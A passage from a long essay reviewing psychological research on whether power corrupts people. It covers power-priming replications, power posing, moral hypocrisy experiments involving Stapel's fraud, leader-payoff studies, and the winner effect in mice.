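In one experiment, Scheepers and colleagues told some participants that they had the "opportunity and freedom" to divide the tokens, and told others that they had the "task and responsibility" to do so. Participants could reasonably have taken the second wording as a hint to be fair. This would be a demand effect, and showing that both groups felt equally powerful doesn't rule it out.

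A good reply is that cultures also work by letting people know what others expect of them, so perhaps the experiment reproduces in a minute what parents and teachers do over twenty years. But a culture has to keep influencing people when their parents and teachers are no longer there, and the experiments measured behaviour almost immediately, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. They also put little at stake. In the delta game that Scheepers and colleagues used, participants divided tokens and the recipient was imaginary.

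The most relevant evidence suggests that people with power may act less responsibly when nobody will check what they do. In a group task that Scholl and colleagues describe, people with power made safer business decisions when their group had high status to lose, which should have made them feel responsible for it. But they did so only when the researchers had said they would hold the decision-maker accountable. Otherwise the effect disappeared and even tended to reverse. The task measured caution, not theft, but the Swiss leaders' failure to keep to their own standards is consistent with this result.

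Power may also change what people think it is for. *Power shapes power construal* examines whether powerful people come to view power more selfishly because they feel entitled. If they do, someone could learn at home to see power as a responsibility, sincerely believe it, and stop believing it after gaining power. A survey showing that powerful people view power selfishly would then not be evidence enough that their culture taught them to.

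The circumstances of a job matter too. In two experiments by Scholl and colleagues, participants who imagined being managers expected to feel more responsible for an assistant they would meet in person than for one they would contact only by phone and email, which fits the social distance theory. In a survey, leaders who felt powerful but weakly attached to their organisation were more favourable towards using power for their own ends, while those who felt strongly attached were not. People who have learned the same things about power may therefore still differ because of who they work with.

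When countries are compared, the effects of culture are hard to separate from those of enforcement. Officials in a country with honest courts may say that power is for serving the public, but they also know that they would probably go to prison for stealing. Their children grow up seeing honest officials and may conclude that this is how officials behave. Enforcement could then have produced the culture, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between countries to culture. The diplomats in New York help separate the two because they all faced the same lack of enforcement and still differed by country, although the link with corruption at home was loose.

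A convincing experiment would remind people from several cultures what power is for, then some weeks later give them all the same chance to secretly take real money from others. If people from cultures that stress responsibility took less, the courts or the experimenter's hints could not easily explain the difference.

### Can a culture only redirect a motive that is already there?

Someone who believes in an evolved status drive can accept that a culture can change how people pursue rank, but would say it didn't give them the wish for it. If villagers admire generous boat owners, an ambitious man has a reason to be generous, and he may enjoy the admiration as much as his brother enjoys the best catch. Maner and Mead's prestige-motivated leaders, who put their groups first, would be an example.

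This reply explains too much, because if greedy and generous leaders both display the drive, neither is evidence for it. People also want many things that evolution can't have prepared them to want, such as rare stamps. A believer in the drive can say that stamp collectors really want to impress other collectors, but that claim needs its own evidence.

The view makes one testable prediction. If culture restrains a motive that is already there, people should see power as an opportunity without being taught, but should have to learn to see it as a responsibility. At first sight, experiments by De Wit and colleagues support this. Leaders who were not prompted to see power either way took about as much advice as those prompted to see it as an opportunity, so opportunity looks like the default.

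Most of the participants in this research were Western, and Scholl and colleagues think that only in Western cultures do people see power as an opportunity by default. Repeating the experiments in East Asia would help test this. If leaders there behaved without any prompt the way Western leaders do after being reminded of their responsibilities, that would suggest that Westerners learn to see power as an opportunity.

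The generosity that Handgraaf and colleagues found is harder for believers in an evolved status drive to explain. If selection favoured taking whatever one can get away with, the allocators should have taken the most from recipients who couldn't refuse. A believer might answer that the drive is directed at rivals, and that someone with no power isn't one. Researchers could test this by having the two players compete before the recipient loses all his power. If the lack of rivalry explains the generosity, an allocator who has just lost to the recipient should offer him little, even though he is now helpless.

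## Do people made to feel powerful behave differently?

A lot of the evidence that power changes people, including several of the experiments on character and culture, comes from a method called power priming. Psychologists make someone feel powerful by indirect means and treat whatever she does next as an effect of power. For example, a student might write about a summer when she ran a kitchen, which gives her no control over anybody. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments on power in which 54% of the manipulations were primes.

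We can learn something about ministers and managers from these experiments if felt power affects people the same way structural power does. Otherwise, we learn mainly how people behave just after recalling past experiences.

### A memory, a card and a fan

Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee introduced the most popular prime in 2003. They asked some participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others to write about a time when someone had power over them. The instructions defined power as controlling whether a person could get something they wanted, or being in a position to evaluate them. The memory was meant to bring back the state of mind that went with it.

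Asking people to remember being in charge has an advantage over assigning them roles. Someone made a manager in an experiment may act decisively because she thinks managers are supposed to, or because planning takes up all her attention. Someone who only remembers being in charge has neither reason.

The first of the three experiments did use roles, though. The researchers randomly assigned 32 students and university staff to be managers or subordinates. The managers expected to direct the building of a Lego model, evaluate the builders and divide a $15 bonus. Before the building started, everyone played one hand of simulated blackjack. They held 16 against a dealer's 10, a bad position in which taking another card slightly improves the odds. Twelve of the 13 managers took the card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates.

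The other two experiments used the recall task. In one, 69% of those who recalled having power moved or switched off a fan blowing in their faces, compared with 42% of those who recalled being under someone else's power. In the other, which involved a shared fund, those who recalled having power acted more, whether acting meant taking from the fund or giving to it.

These studies were small. The difference in blackjack would no longer have been statistically significant if one more manager had declined the card, and neither would the fan result if one more person had left the fan alone. In the fan experiment, the participants who recalled having power also went on to divide lottery tickets between themselves and someone else. This gave them a little real control, so the experiment didn't test the effect of memory alone.

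Many psychologists adopted the recall task anyway, and claims about the effects of feeling powerful grew broader. Columbia Business School's *The ability to act powerful* links recalling a time when one had power with better performance in job interviews, presentations and exams. Burgmer and Englich reported in 2012 that the recall task made people better at golf, and that a word search containing words about power made them better at darts.

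### Trying to get the same results again

The golf result was a good one to check because the effect was large and putts can be scored without interpretation. Burgmer and Englich gave each participant eight putts. Those who had recalled having power holed about 3.3 on average, compared with 2.3 in the control group, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. But the study was small enough that the true difference could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 1.38 standard deviations.

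In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) repeated the golf experiment with 73 students, who expected a piece of candy for each successful putt. The group that recalled having power holed an average of 4.25 putts, and the control group 4.05. The researchers wondered whether the task had been too easy, so they doubled the distance and tested another 70 people. The power group again did better, by 2.31 putts to 1.71, but the difference could easily be chance. They then had 461 people online trace shapes with a cursor that moved the wrong way, as in a mirror, and power made practically no difference.

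Across all four experiments, the effect was 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Adding the original results raised it to 0.19, only just distinguishable from zero. So power may help a little with golf, but much less than the first study suggested.

In the first replication, raters saw far more power in the power group's essays than in the control group's. But when Cusack and colleagues asked the participants how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, the two groups gave nearly the same answer. This may explain some of the trouble with recall tasks. The control group had described an ordinary interaction from the day before, and someone may feel fully in charge during an interaction as ordinary as lunch with a friend.

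Other replication attempts have also failed. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel claimed in 2009 that two kinds of power, influence over others and freedom from others' influence, both make people readier to pursue what they want, as approach-inhibition theory predicts. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* tested the claim with 295 people, compared with 113 in the original study, and did not find the effect. People primed with influence did stereotype less than those primed with freedom, but neither group differed reliably from a control group.

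*From Power to Inaction*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records one attempt to repeat a study of how power combines with mixed feelings, and that attempt also failed.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) is the broadest check of whether temporarily making people feel powerful changes how much they help, donate or cooperate. It pooled 106 results from 48 papers and 14,871 people. Overall, making people feel powerful had no reliable effect. For recall tasks, the estimate was −0.03 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

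### Was the memory too hard to find?

Defenders of the recall task attribute its failures to participants' difficulty in remembering a time when they had power. *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which the effects shrank or reversed when participants found such a memory hard to retrieve. This makes sense, because someone who struggles to think of anyone she has had power over may end up feeling less powerful than when she started.

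This explanation doesn't fit the golf data very well. When Cusack and colleagues dropped the participants whose essays didn't match their group, the power group's small advantage shrank in one golf experiment and became a small disadvantage in the other. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because an essay can describe a lot of power and still have been hard to write.

The history of a more famous prime is a reason to be wary of explanations like this. In the 1990s John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words related to old age. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), researchers who failed to get Bargh's result often published their studies as discoveries of when the effect occurs, because they looked only at an effect's direction and ignored its size. The 15 tests available by 2012 were so inconsistent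 that a new study might have found anything from a slight reversal to a huge effect. Large preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis in advance, later failed to find the effect.

Remembering a time when you had power, such as running a kitchen, is a more meaningful prompt than unscrambling words about old age, so power priming could be sound even though elderly priming wasn't. But if supporters add a new condition after every failed experiment, the claim becomes very hard to test. Those who favour the ease-of-retrieval explanation could settle the matter by measuring how easily people recall their memories, setting the required level of ease in advance, and letting sceptics run the experiment.

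### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Someone who has just written a page about having power, and is then asked whether she takes risks, may guess what the experiment is testing. If she answers as she thinks a powerful person would, the experimenter will mistake a demand effect for an effect of power. The guard at Stanford who was told to be tough is an extreme case, but people can pick up on much weaker hints.

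Khademi and colleagues measured how serious this problem is in an online study of 1,632 people. Half did the recall task, writing about having power or about being under someone else's power. The other half joined groups in which one person, the allocator, divided five lottery tickets among five strangers while an observer watched. Allocators couldn't keep any tickets but had complete control over who got them. The instructions never mentioned power. The researchers then asked half the people in each version how powerful they felt. Psychologists call such a question a manipulation check and often ask it before measuring anything else.

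At the end, participants could earn ten cents by picking the study's topic from 18 options. They also had to guess the hypothesis. The table shows how many correctly answered that power increases risk-taking.

| | Not asked how powerful they felt | Asked how powerful they felt |
|---|---|---|
| Shared out or watched real tickets | 7% | 32% |
| Recalled having or lacking power | 33% | 46% |

The 7% is close to the one in 18 who would pick the right option by luck. So with real control and no awkward question, hardly anyone seems to have worked out what the study was about, while nearly half did in the version that many researchers use. Both figures are probably too high, because the bonus and the list of options made people think harder. When Khademi and colleagues simply asked what the study was about, only 11% of the recall group and 3% of the ticket group showed that they knew.

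Knowing the hypothesis doesn't mean acting on it. The researchers therefore measured willingness to take risks in three ways:

- Participants rated themselves on a seven-point scale.
- They inflated balloons on a screen, earning points for each puff but losing that balloon's points if it burst.
- They chose repeatedly between a certain sum of money and a 50% chance of $7.

The balloon and lottery tasks paid real money, so participants who acted boldly to please the experimenter could lose money. Power raised the self-rating by 0.17 points, a small but statistically significant effect, but had no significant effect on the balloon or lottery tasks.

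The effect on the self-rating was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the results for the paid tasks are consistent with any effect up to roughly 0.12. An equally small effect on real choices could therefore have gone unnoticed, so the experiment doesn't quite establish that power changes only what people say about themselves and not how they behave. It does show that any effect on risk-taking, on any of the measures, was far smaller than a reader of the early studies would expect.

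It also doesn't show that demand caused the effect on self-ratings. The effect was 1% in the version where almost nobody guessed the hypothesis and between 4 and 6% in the other three, which is the pattern demand would produce. But none of the four figures was significant on its own, and they didn't differ reliably from one another.

A further difficulty is that online workers widely dislike recall tasks, as Rinderknecht (2019) points out in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power*. Khademi and colleagues quote his finding that 41% of them encounter such tasks at least weekly. Someone who has already written many essays about being in charge may not feel much power while writing another. In Khademi and colleagues' own sample, a quarter of those who did the recall task had seen one before. Of these, 47% guessed the hypothesis, but so did 37% of the people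 who were new to the task.

### Is it the powerless who change?

Suppose an experiment finds that people who recall having power speak up more than people who recall lacking it. Recalling power may have made the first group bolder, or it may have had no effect and remembering, say, a bullying boss may have made the second group timid.

Whether power or powerlessness changes people matters a lot for explaining corruption. If only powerlessness does, a new mayor behaves differently because she is no longer somebody's subordinate and can act as she always would have if left alone, not because office has transformed her.

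Most experiments can't show whether the difference comes from high power or low power. *Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018), the review of 399 studies mentioned above, found that 64% compared high power with low power and had no neutral group. More than half of those studies still credited the result to high power, while only 6% credited it to low power. Only 17% of all the studies included high power, low power and a neutral group.

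Schaerer and colleagues then ran two large experiments that included the missing group, the second a preregistered repeat of the first with different people. Participants with low power took less action, and this effect of lacking power is one finding in this area that does seem to hold up. People with high and low power were equally likely to treat others as objects. This seems to have come from being in an unequal relationship at all, whichever side a person was on, whereas approach-inhibition theory says that seeing others as means to an end is a habit of the powerful. An employee, for example, can see her boss as a route to promotion.

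Some evidence suggests that feeling powerful changes people more than feeling powerless does. Galinsky and colleagues had another 17 people play the blackjack hand without giving them a role, and 59% took the card, almost the same as the subordinates. The managers were therefore the unusual group in that experiment, though 17 people is a small sample. Sabey and colleagues found that power has a stronger link with approach than with inhibition. That might seem to support the same conclusion, but a link between power and boldness would appear just as clearly if powerful people were normal and powerless people had become less bold.

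Low power may drive most of the effects, but few experiments were designed to test this. This possibility also mattered in the best-known dispute about feeling powerful, which was about how people stand.

### Power posing

In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported an experiment with 42 people in *Power Posing*. Some held two expansive postures for a minute each, such as leaning back with their feet on a desk. The others held two contracted ones, with their arms and legs drawn in. Everyone then had $2, which they could keep or bet on a die roll with an even chance of doubling it. The researchers took saliva samples before and after the poses to measure testosterone, a hormone linked with dominance, and cortisol, which rises under stress.

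The expansive group said they felt more powerful and in charge, and 86% of them took the gamble, compared with 60% of the contracted group. Testosterone rose and cortisol fell in the expansive group, while the opposite happened in the contracted group. If this was right, holding a posture for two minutes could cause some of the same changes in the body that high rank was supposed to cause. Cuddy's 2012 TED talk about it became one of the most watched ever, and many people started holding expansive poses in toilets before job interviews.

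Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people, nearly five times as many. A computer gave the instructions, so that an experimenter who hoped for a particular result couldn't influence anyone. People in expansive postures again said they felt more powerful. But they took no more risks, and their hormone levels did not change.

Carney, Cuddy and Yap replied that the two studies differed in ways that might matter. For instance, Ranehill's participants held the poses for six minutes in total, which could have been uncomfortable. Carney and her colleagues also listed 33 published experiments that had found effects of expansive posture. It seems unlikely that all 33 would be wrong, unless a great many other experiments had found no effect and were never published.

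#### What a p-curve can reveal

Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn tested that possibility with a method called the p-curve. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if there is no real effect. Journals prefer results with p-values below 0.05, so many such results can be published even when there is no real effect. The p-curve shows how small the p-values of these published results are, without using the unpublished failures.

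If there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so a fifth of the significant results should fall below 0.01, a fifth between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. If the effect is real, small values are much more common. For studies big enough to detect it 80% of the time, about 74% of the significant results should fall below 0.01 and only about 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. If researchers kept trying different analyses until one gave a significant result, too many results should fall just under 0.05.

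The p-curve for the 33 experiments was flat. Simmons and Simonsohn, who posted their analysis in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2017, concluded that this is what we would expect if posture had no effect and only studies that found one by chance had been published. Taken together, the 33 experiments gave no good reason to believe in an effect, though this doesn't prove there is none.

#### Carney changes her mind

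In September 2016 Carney wrote on her university web page, "I do not believe that 'power pose' effects are real." She also explained how the 2010 results had come about.

The researchers tested people in batches and checked the results along the way. They asked several questions about feeling powerful and reported the ones that showed an effect. For the gamble, one standard test gave a p-value of 0.052 and another gave 0.05, and they reported the smaller. Each choice can look harmless at the time, but together they can make noise look statistically significant.

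Carney also pointed out a flaw in the hormone result. Participants learned immediately whether they had won the gamble, and winning can raise testosterone. More of the expansive group gambled, so more of them could win. Any rise in testosterone may have come from winning $2 rather than from the posture.

Cuddy defended the effect in 2018, when she, Jack Schultz and Nathan Fosse published a p-curve analysis of a larger set of 55 studies. It showed clear signs of a real effect, especially on feelings of power. Simmons, Simonsohn and Leif Nelson replied that much of this evidence came from a few extreme results. Marcus Credé pointed out that nearly all of these studies compared expansive postures with contracted ones rather than neutral ones, so a difference might only mean that sitting hunched up with your arms crossed makes you feel bad.

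#### The preregistered studies

By then several teams had tested posing with preregistered designs, which rule out most of the flexible choices Carney described. In *Embodying Power*, 305 people held expansive or contracted poses while looking straight ahead or at the ground. The researchers explain in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they had expected a direct gaze to strengthen the effect of the pose. Neither posture nor gaze changed how people gambled or bargained, and people in expansive poses reported feeling less powerful than those in contracted poses.

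A journal then published a set of preregistered studies in a 2017 special issue. According to Khademi and colleagues, posing in these studies and Ranehill's affected only how powerful people said they felt. Quentin Gronau and colleagues pooled the results on felt power and found good evidence of a small effect. The evidence weakened when they left out people who had already heard of power posing, as we'd expect if some participants were reporting what they thought was supposed to happen.

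The largest review of power posing is a 2022 meta-analysis by Robert Körner and colleagues, covering about 10,000 people. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Körner and Astrid Schütz say that holding an expansive pose for a minute or two can make people feel better. They found no effect on physiology and think it is still unclear whether posing can change behaviour.

| | Felt more powerful | Behaved differently | Hormones changed |
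|---|---|---|---|
| Carney, Cuddy and Yap, 42 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranehill and colleagues, 200 people | Yes | No | No |
| *Embodying Power*, 305 people | No, less powerful | No | Not tested |
| Körner and colleagues, about 10,000 people | Yes | Unclear | No |

In another meta-analysis from the same period, Emma Elkjær and colleagues looked separately at the few studies that included a neutral posture. Their results suggest that Credé was right to worry, since the differences seemed to come mostly from the contracted poses. An expansive pose may have no benefit over a neutral one.

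### Feelings are easy to move

People who hold a powerful pose or recall having power often say they feel more powerful. Their behaviour changes less, if at all, when a choice requires them to give something up, and in the posing studies their hormone levels didn't change along with their feelings.

The original claim was that a few minutes of priming were enough to change behaviour. A believer in priming could say that feelings change first and behaviour takes longer, which may be true of people who hold office for years, but this gives up that claim. Demand effects could also produce reports of feeling powerful more easily than they could produce the other results. Someone who has stood with her hands on her hips for two minutes can probably guess why a psychologist is asking whether she feels in charge, and she loses nothing by saying yes.

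It can take very little to make people feel powerful, so the feeling may be a poor guide to how much power they have. In Khademi and colleagues' study, allocators gave out lottery tickets that each offered a stranger a 1 in 10 chance of winning a dollar. An allocator with five tickets controlled about 50 cents in expected winnings and could keep none of it. In a pretest, allocators rated their own power at 5.2 out of 7, on average, while observers rated theirs at 2.6.

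### Studies that give people real control

None of this weakens the field evidence, because the diplomats in New York really could ignore parking rules and weren't just remembering a time when they had power. Nor does it weaken the experiments that give people structural power, above all the Swiss one by Bendahan and colleagues, in which leaders could take real money from their followers.

But the difference between real and fake power doesn't fully explain the results, because some studies of real power also found no clear effect. Khademi and colleagues' allocators had real control but took no more risks than the observers. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, giving people an actual position or actual control had no reliable effect on helping (−0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.15).

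In that analysis, it did matter whether other people would know about the helpful act. When others would know, participants with power helped more, by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody would know, they helped less, by 0.37, though that figure fell just short of significance. This would fit the accountability view well, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two estimates come from only 10 and 13 results. Some entries in the published tables also can't be right. One lists an effect of −0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.14.

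The Swiss leaders could profit from their power, while the allocators couldn't keep the tickets they shared out and so had nothing to gain from abusing theirs. The experiments with real control are therefore consistent with the idea that people use power differently when they can gain from it, but that having power changes little else about how they behave. According to approach-inhibition theory, power also makes people bolder in general. If so, the allocators should have pumped up their balloons further. But they only gave away five tickets, and a longer and greater experience of power, such as running a company for ten years, might have that effect.

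The doubts about priming also apply to other explanations. The finding that power makes communally minded people more responsible and others more selfish came from priming studies, including the one with the professor's chair. So did some of the evidence that people behave better after recalling power as a responsibility. Those claims may be true, but they now need tests in which somebody's money or job is at stake. The doubts weaken the evolutionary account least, because its defenders never said that remembering rank should have the same effect as having it. For the same reason, successful priming studies could not have supported it much.

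## Do the powerful exempt themselves from their own rules?

A head of department might discipline a colleague for padding his expenses and then pad her own. Psychologists call this moral hypocrisy, which means judging other people more strictly than oneself. She would be dishonest but not a hypocrite if she thought everyone else was allowed to do the same.

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) argue in *Power Increases Hypocrisy* that power makes people hypocritical through entitlement, the belief that one deserves more than others. People with a recognised right to tell others how to behave, such as judges, teachers and police officers, may come to feel entitled both to lay down the rules and to bend them a little for themselves.

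### Five experiments with Dutch students

The first experiment was the only one to measure cheating. The researchers gave 61 students the recall task. Half the students then rolled two ten-sided dice in a private cubicle to determine how many lottery tickets they had won, from 0 to 99, and reported the result themselves. The lottery prizes were €100, €50 and €25. The other half rated how acceptable it is for people to over-report their travel expenses.

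Students who had recalled having power reported more tickets than those who had recalled lacking it (p = 0.04). They also judged people who inflate their expenses more harshly, though that difference could more easily be chance (p = 0.08). But no student did both tasks, and the tasks involved different offences, so the experiment can't show that anyone broke a rule they had just upheld.

The other experiments asked about a single offence. Some students rated how acceptable it would be if they did it themselves, and others rated it for someone called Renee, Kim or Chris. The table shows how much higher the offence was rated, on a nine-point scale of acceptability, when it was the student's own. A negative number means students were harder on themselves.

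| How students were led to feel powerful or powerless | Offence | Powerful | Powerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a prime minister or a civil servant (42 students) | Speeding when late | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| Recalling power or the lack of it (88 students) | Leaving extra wages off a tax return | 0.94 | −0.86 |
| Solving a word puzzle about power or the lack of it (42 students) | Keeping a stolen bike that the thief had abandoned | 1.50 | −1.54 |
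| Recalling a deserved position (part of a group of 105) | Keeping the bike | 1.81 | −0.31 |
| Recalling an undeserved position (the rest of the 105) | Keeping the bike | −2.13 | −0.79 |

In the first four rows, powerful students were easier on themselves than on others, although two of the four differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Powerless students were significantly harder on themselves in two of the experiments. Lammers and colleagues hadn't expected this and invented the word "hypercrisy" for it.

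None of the experiments had a neutral group, and the researchers think most people are somewhat hypocritical by default. If so, the powerful students may have shown an ordinary amount of hypocrisy, and the result that needs explaining is the lack of it among the powerless students.

Lammers and colleagues predicted that people who saw their power as undeserved would not be hypocritical, because they would feel no entitlement. The last row shows that hypocrisy instead reversed in this group, with students harsher on themselves than on others by more than two points.

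This fits the entitlement theory, but guilt could also explain it. A student asked to recall a time when he had power he wasn't entitled to may remember bullying a younger brother, and that memory could make him hard on himself whatever he thinks about power. The researchers checked that mood didn't account for their results, but they asked about feeling cheerful or sad, not guilty. Each of the eight conditions also had only about 13 students.

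### One of the authors was a fraud

Diederik Stapel, the second author, turned out to have fabricated data. Levelt (2013), who chaired one of the committees that investigated him, counts 55 of his 137 publications as fraudulent and reports serious evidence of fraud in another 10.

Levelt's committee examined the hypocrisy paper and did not list it among the papers in which it found fraud. It did find fraud in another paper by Lammers and Stapel, on racist bias in legal decisions. Stapel had supposedly collected that paper's data from judges, and he later admitted the fraud.

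The committee didn't find fraud in the 2009 paper on influence and freedom by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel either, but *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* did not reproduce its effects on boldness.

Some statistics in the hypocrisy paper also don't match its sample sizes. The main test in the first bike experiment implies 74 participants, but there were 42. The other figures fit 42, so this is probably a typing mistake. The tax experiment had 88 participants, but its main test and the effect size reported with it fit 72 better. Neither discrepancy would change the conclusions much.

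A bigger concern is that the effects are large and the groups are small. In the first four rows of the table, powerful students' judgments of themselves and of others differ by 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect of power on golf was about as large at first but nearly vanished in larger studies.

All five experiments gave p-values below 0.07. If the effect is real and as strong as the five main tests suggest on average, the chance of this was about one in four by a rough calculation, which isn't suspicious. But early estimates are often too high, and if the real effect is a third smaller, the chance falls to about 2%. In that case there were probably some unpublished failures, or some flexibility in how the researchers analysed the successful experiments.

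No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of the five experiments. The closest test is of an earlier finding by Valdesolo and DeSteno (2007), whose method of comparing judgements Lammers and colleagues used. They found that people forgive an offence more readily when a member of their own group commits it. Robertson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, with 610 Americans in arbitrary groups and 606 others in political ones. FORRT lists the replication as failed in *Moral Hypocrisy*. The study didn't involve power, so it doesn't refute Lammers and colleagues, but it is a reason to be less confident in a similar effect found with far fewer people.

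The claim that power makes people stricter about others has a little more support. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Wiltermuth and Flynn in which people who recalled having power felt more certain when judging other people's ethical lapses. But that study also relied on recall, so it has the same weaknesses as other priming studies.

### Real power and moral reasoning

The best evidence that people with power break their own rules still comes from the Swiss leaders. But the leaders didn't judge anyone else in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether they held others to a stricter standard.

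Giurge and colleagues used nearly the same design to find that leaders with more followers reason in a less principled way. Students became leaders or followers according to which seat they happened to pick. Leaders learned how many followers they had and which payments they could choose, then worked through three moral dilemmas before making their choice. In one, a doctor must decide whether to give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. The students ranked the considerations that mattered most to them, and their score was the percentage that appealed to principles such as justice and everyone's wellbeing.

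The 149 leaders in the analysis scored 39 on average. Having three followers instead of one lowered the score by 6.6 points, about half a standard deviation. Having more ways to divide the money had no reliable effect.

The choices about money showed the opposite pattern. Of the leaders with three options, 25% chose a selfish one, compared with 51% of those with four. The fourth option let a leader with one follower keep €18.50 and leave the follower 50 cents. But 39% of leaders with one follower chose selfishly, compared with 36% of those with three. Extra followers had made leaders a good deal more selfish in the Swiss experiment, so that part of its result did not replicate.

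Giurge and colleagues suggest that having more followers weakens leaders' principles and so makes them more selfish. But leaders with more followers weren't more selfish, so it's hard to see how this could be right. Leaders who scored lower on principles did choose slightly more selfishly. However, the researchers settled on the analysis that supports their explanation only after an earlier one fitted the data poorly, and the link was no longer significant once they also adjusted for factors such as age and gender.

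A lower score doesn't necessarily mean more selfish thinking, either. The test is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which puts respect for existing laws and norms one level below reasoning from principles. A leader who switched from principles to strict rule-following would therefore lose points, and so would one who switched to self-interest. Lammers and colleagues expect powerful people to become stricter about rules when judging others, and the dilemmas were all about others. So the result might support their theory, but we can't tell from the published scores which kind of reasoning replaced the principled kind.

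Lammers and Stapel claimed something closer to self-exemption in an earlier paper, which Giurge and colleagues also describe. They reported that power makes people rely on rules when a decision doesn't affect them, and on consequences when they stand to benefit. On this account, a minister would tell a constituent that the planning laws apply to everybody, but defend his own illegal extension by citing the jobs it created.

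### Does being rich have the same effect?

In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues linked high social class to unethical conduct, and people often cite their work as evidence that power corrupts. Other psychologists dispute the link. Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that power corrupts, because wealth isn't the same as power. A rich stranger who pushes into a queue, for example, doesn't control anything that the people behind her need.

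The social-class studies could still be relevant to entitlement, because rich people may feel they deserve better treatment whether or not they are in charge of anyone. But researchers can't assign class at random, and rich people also differ from others in upbringing, education and how easily they can pay a fine. If rich people do break more rules, part of the reason may be that the penalties hurt them less.

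Experiments on power itself have more mixed results. According to Giurge and colleagues, Dubois, Rucker and Galinsky found in 2015 that power made people more willing to lie to benefit themselves but less willing to lie to benefit someone else. A general contempt for rules would have made them more willing to tell both kinds of lie.

### Having to explain oneself

Lammers and colleagues think that ordinary people could restrain hypocritical leaders by gossiping about them. This fits poorly with their argument that powerful people are less likely to follow rules because they care less about disapproval. If that argument is right, gossip should work least well on the leaders who most need restraining. It could still work if leaders fear losing their position over a bad reputation, but then they are responding to a threat and may still feel just as entitled.

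Laboratory studies suggest that accountability affects how powerful people behave. Rus and colleagues reported in 2012 that powerful leaders favoured themselves less when allocating resources if they had to account for their decisions. Pitesa and Thau found in 2013 that making people justify how they reached a decision curbed self-serving choices, but making them answer for the result did not.

The difference makes sense in the case of someone investing other people's savings. If her bosses judge her only on the result, she can take a reckless bet that would earn her a bonus and hope it succeeds. If they judge her on how she decided, she has to give reasons other than the bonus that would persuade them even if the bet failed.

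Having to explain how they reached a decision might also make it harder for powerful people to exempt themselves. If a head of department has to write down why her dinner counted as a business expense, she has stated a rule, and her colleague can ask why it didn't cover his. But these studies were about what people take or risk, not how they judge others, so they don't show that accountability removes the double standard. She may become more careful about her own receipts while still believing she deserves the dinner.

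Giurge and colleagues' data provide weak evidence that scrutiny matters. They had left out leaders from sessions so small that the students could work out who was who. When they put those leaders back in, the extra payment option no longer significantly increased selfishness. The researchers suggest that leaders may behave better when they can identify their followers, but only about a dozen leaders were added, so the change may be noise.

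### What a sense of entitlement would explain

If powerful people exempt themselves from rules only when they feel entitled to their power, that supports the cultural view. Societies teach people what makes a position legitimate, such as winning an election or being the eldest son. The same position could therefore corrupt a ruler who thinks it is his by right but not one who thinks he usurped it.

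If undeserved power doesn't loosen restraint, that would be harder to explain with approach-inhibition theory, because undeserved power puts the same rewards within reach and should have the same effect. A defender could say that people with undeserved power stay cautious because they expect to lose it. But in Maner and Mead's studies, leaders who liked being dominant behaved worst when they might lose their position.

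The evolutionary argument gets some support, because Yudkowsky's reformer is supposed to feel, once in power, that he deserves its rewards. But selection should also have weakened the scruples of men who seized power by force, since extra food would have fed their children just as well. Perhaps usurpers had more reason to fear revolt and did better by restraining themselves, but the students in the bike experiment had no revolt to fear.

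Neither the disappearance of abuse under scrutiny nor a fall in corruption after an audit can help us choose among these explanations. In terms of the bribery condition, entitlement lowers *M*, but a high enough *p* will stop an official no matter what lowered *M*. These experiments also don't test the view that power reveals character, because none of them measured character beforehand.

Entitlement also can't be the full explanation. Giurge and colleagues' leaders got their position through a choice of seat rather than by earning it, and about half of those with the most tempting options still took money from their followers. They may have thought that a random draw was a fair way to get the job, so the experiment doesn't quite rule entitlement out. In a better experiment, researchers would tell some leaders that they had earned the role in a test and others that they had got it through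 a clerical error, then let all of them take money with no chance of anyone finding out.

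## Does winning make people seek more dominance?

Most people who hold power got it by beating someone, whether in an election, a war or a competition for promotion. If each victory made them more eager for the next, they could become more domineering even before they gained power. Biologists have found a similar pattern in many animals, called the winner effect, in which an animal that has just won a contest is more likely to win the next one.

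A mouse may win two contests in a row simply because it is strong. To show that the first win helped to cause the second, researchers have to control the outcome of the first contest.

### Rigged fights

Oyegbile and Marler (2005), in *Winning fights elevates testosterone levels in California mice*, tested whether winning fights makes males of this fiercely territorial species more likely to win later ones. They randomly assigned 40 males to win zero, one, two or three fights, and arranged the wins by sending in small, mildly sedated intruders. Each male then faced a larger, fully alert opponent that had won a fight the day before. Males with three earlier wins beat this opponent significantly more often than males with none. With only ten males in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether one or two wins helped.

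Among the male mice that won the final fight, those that had won more earlier fights had higher testosterone 45 minutes later. Earlier wins might therefore have improved the mice's chances of winning by raising testosterone, but they could also have raised testosterone and improved those chances separately.

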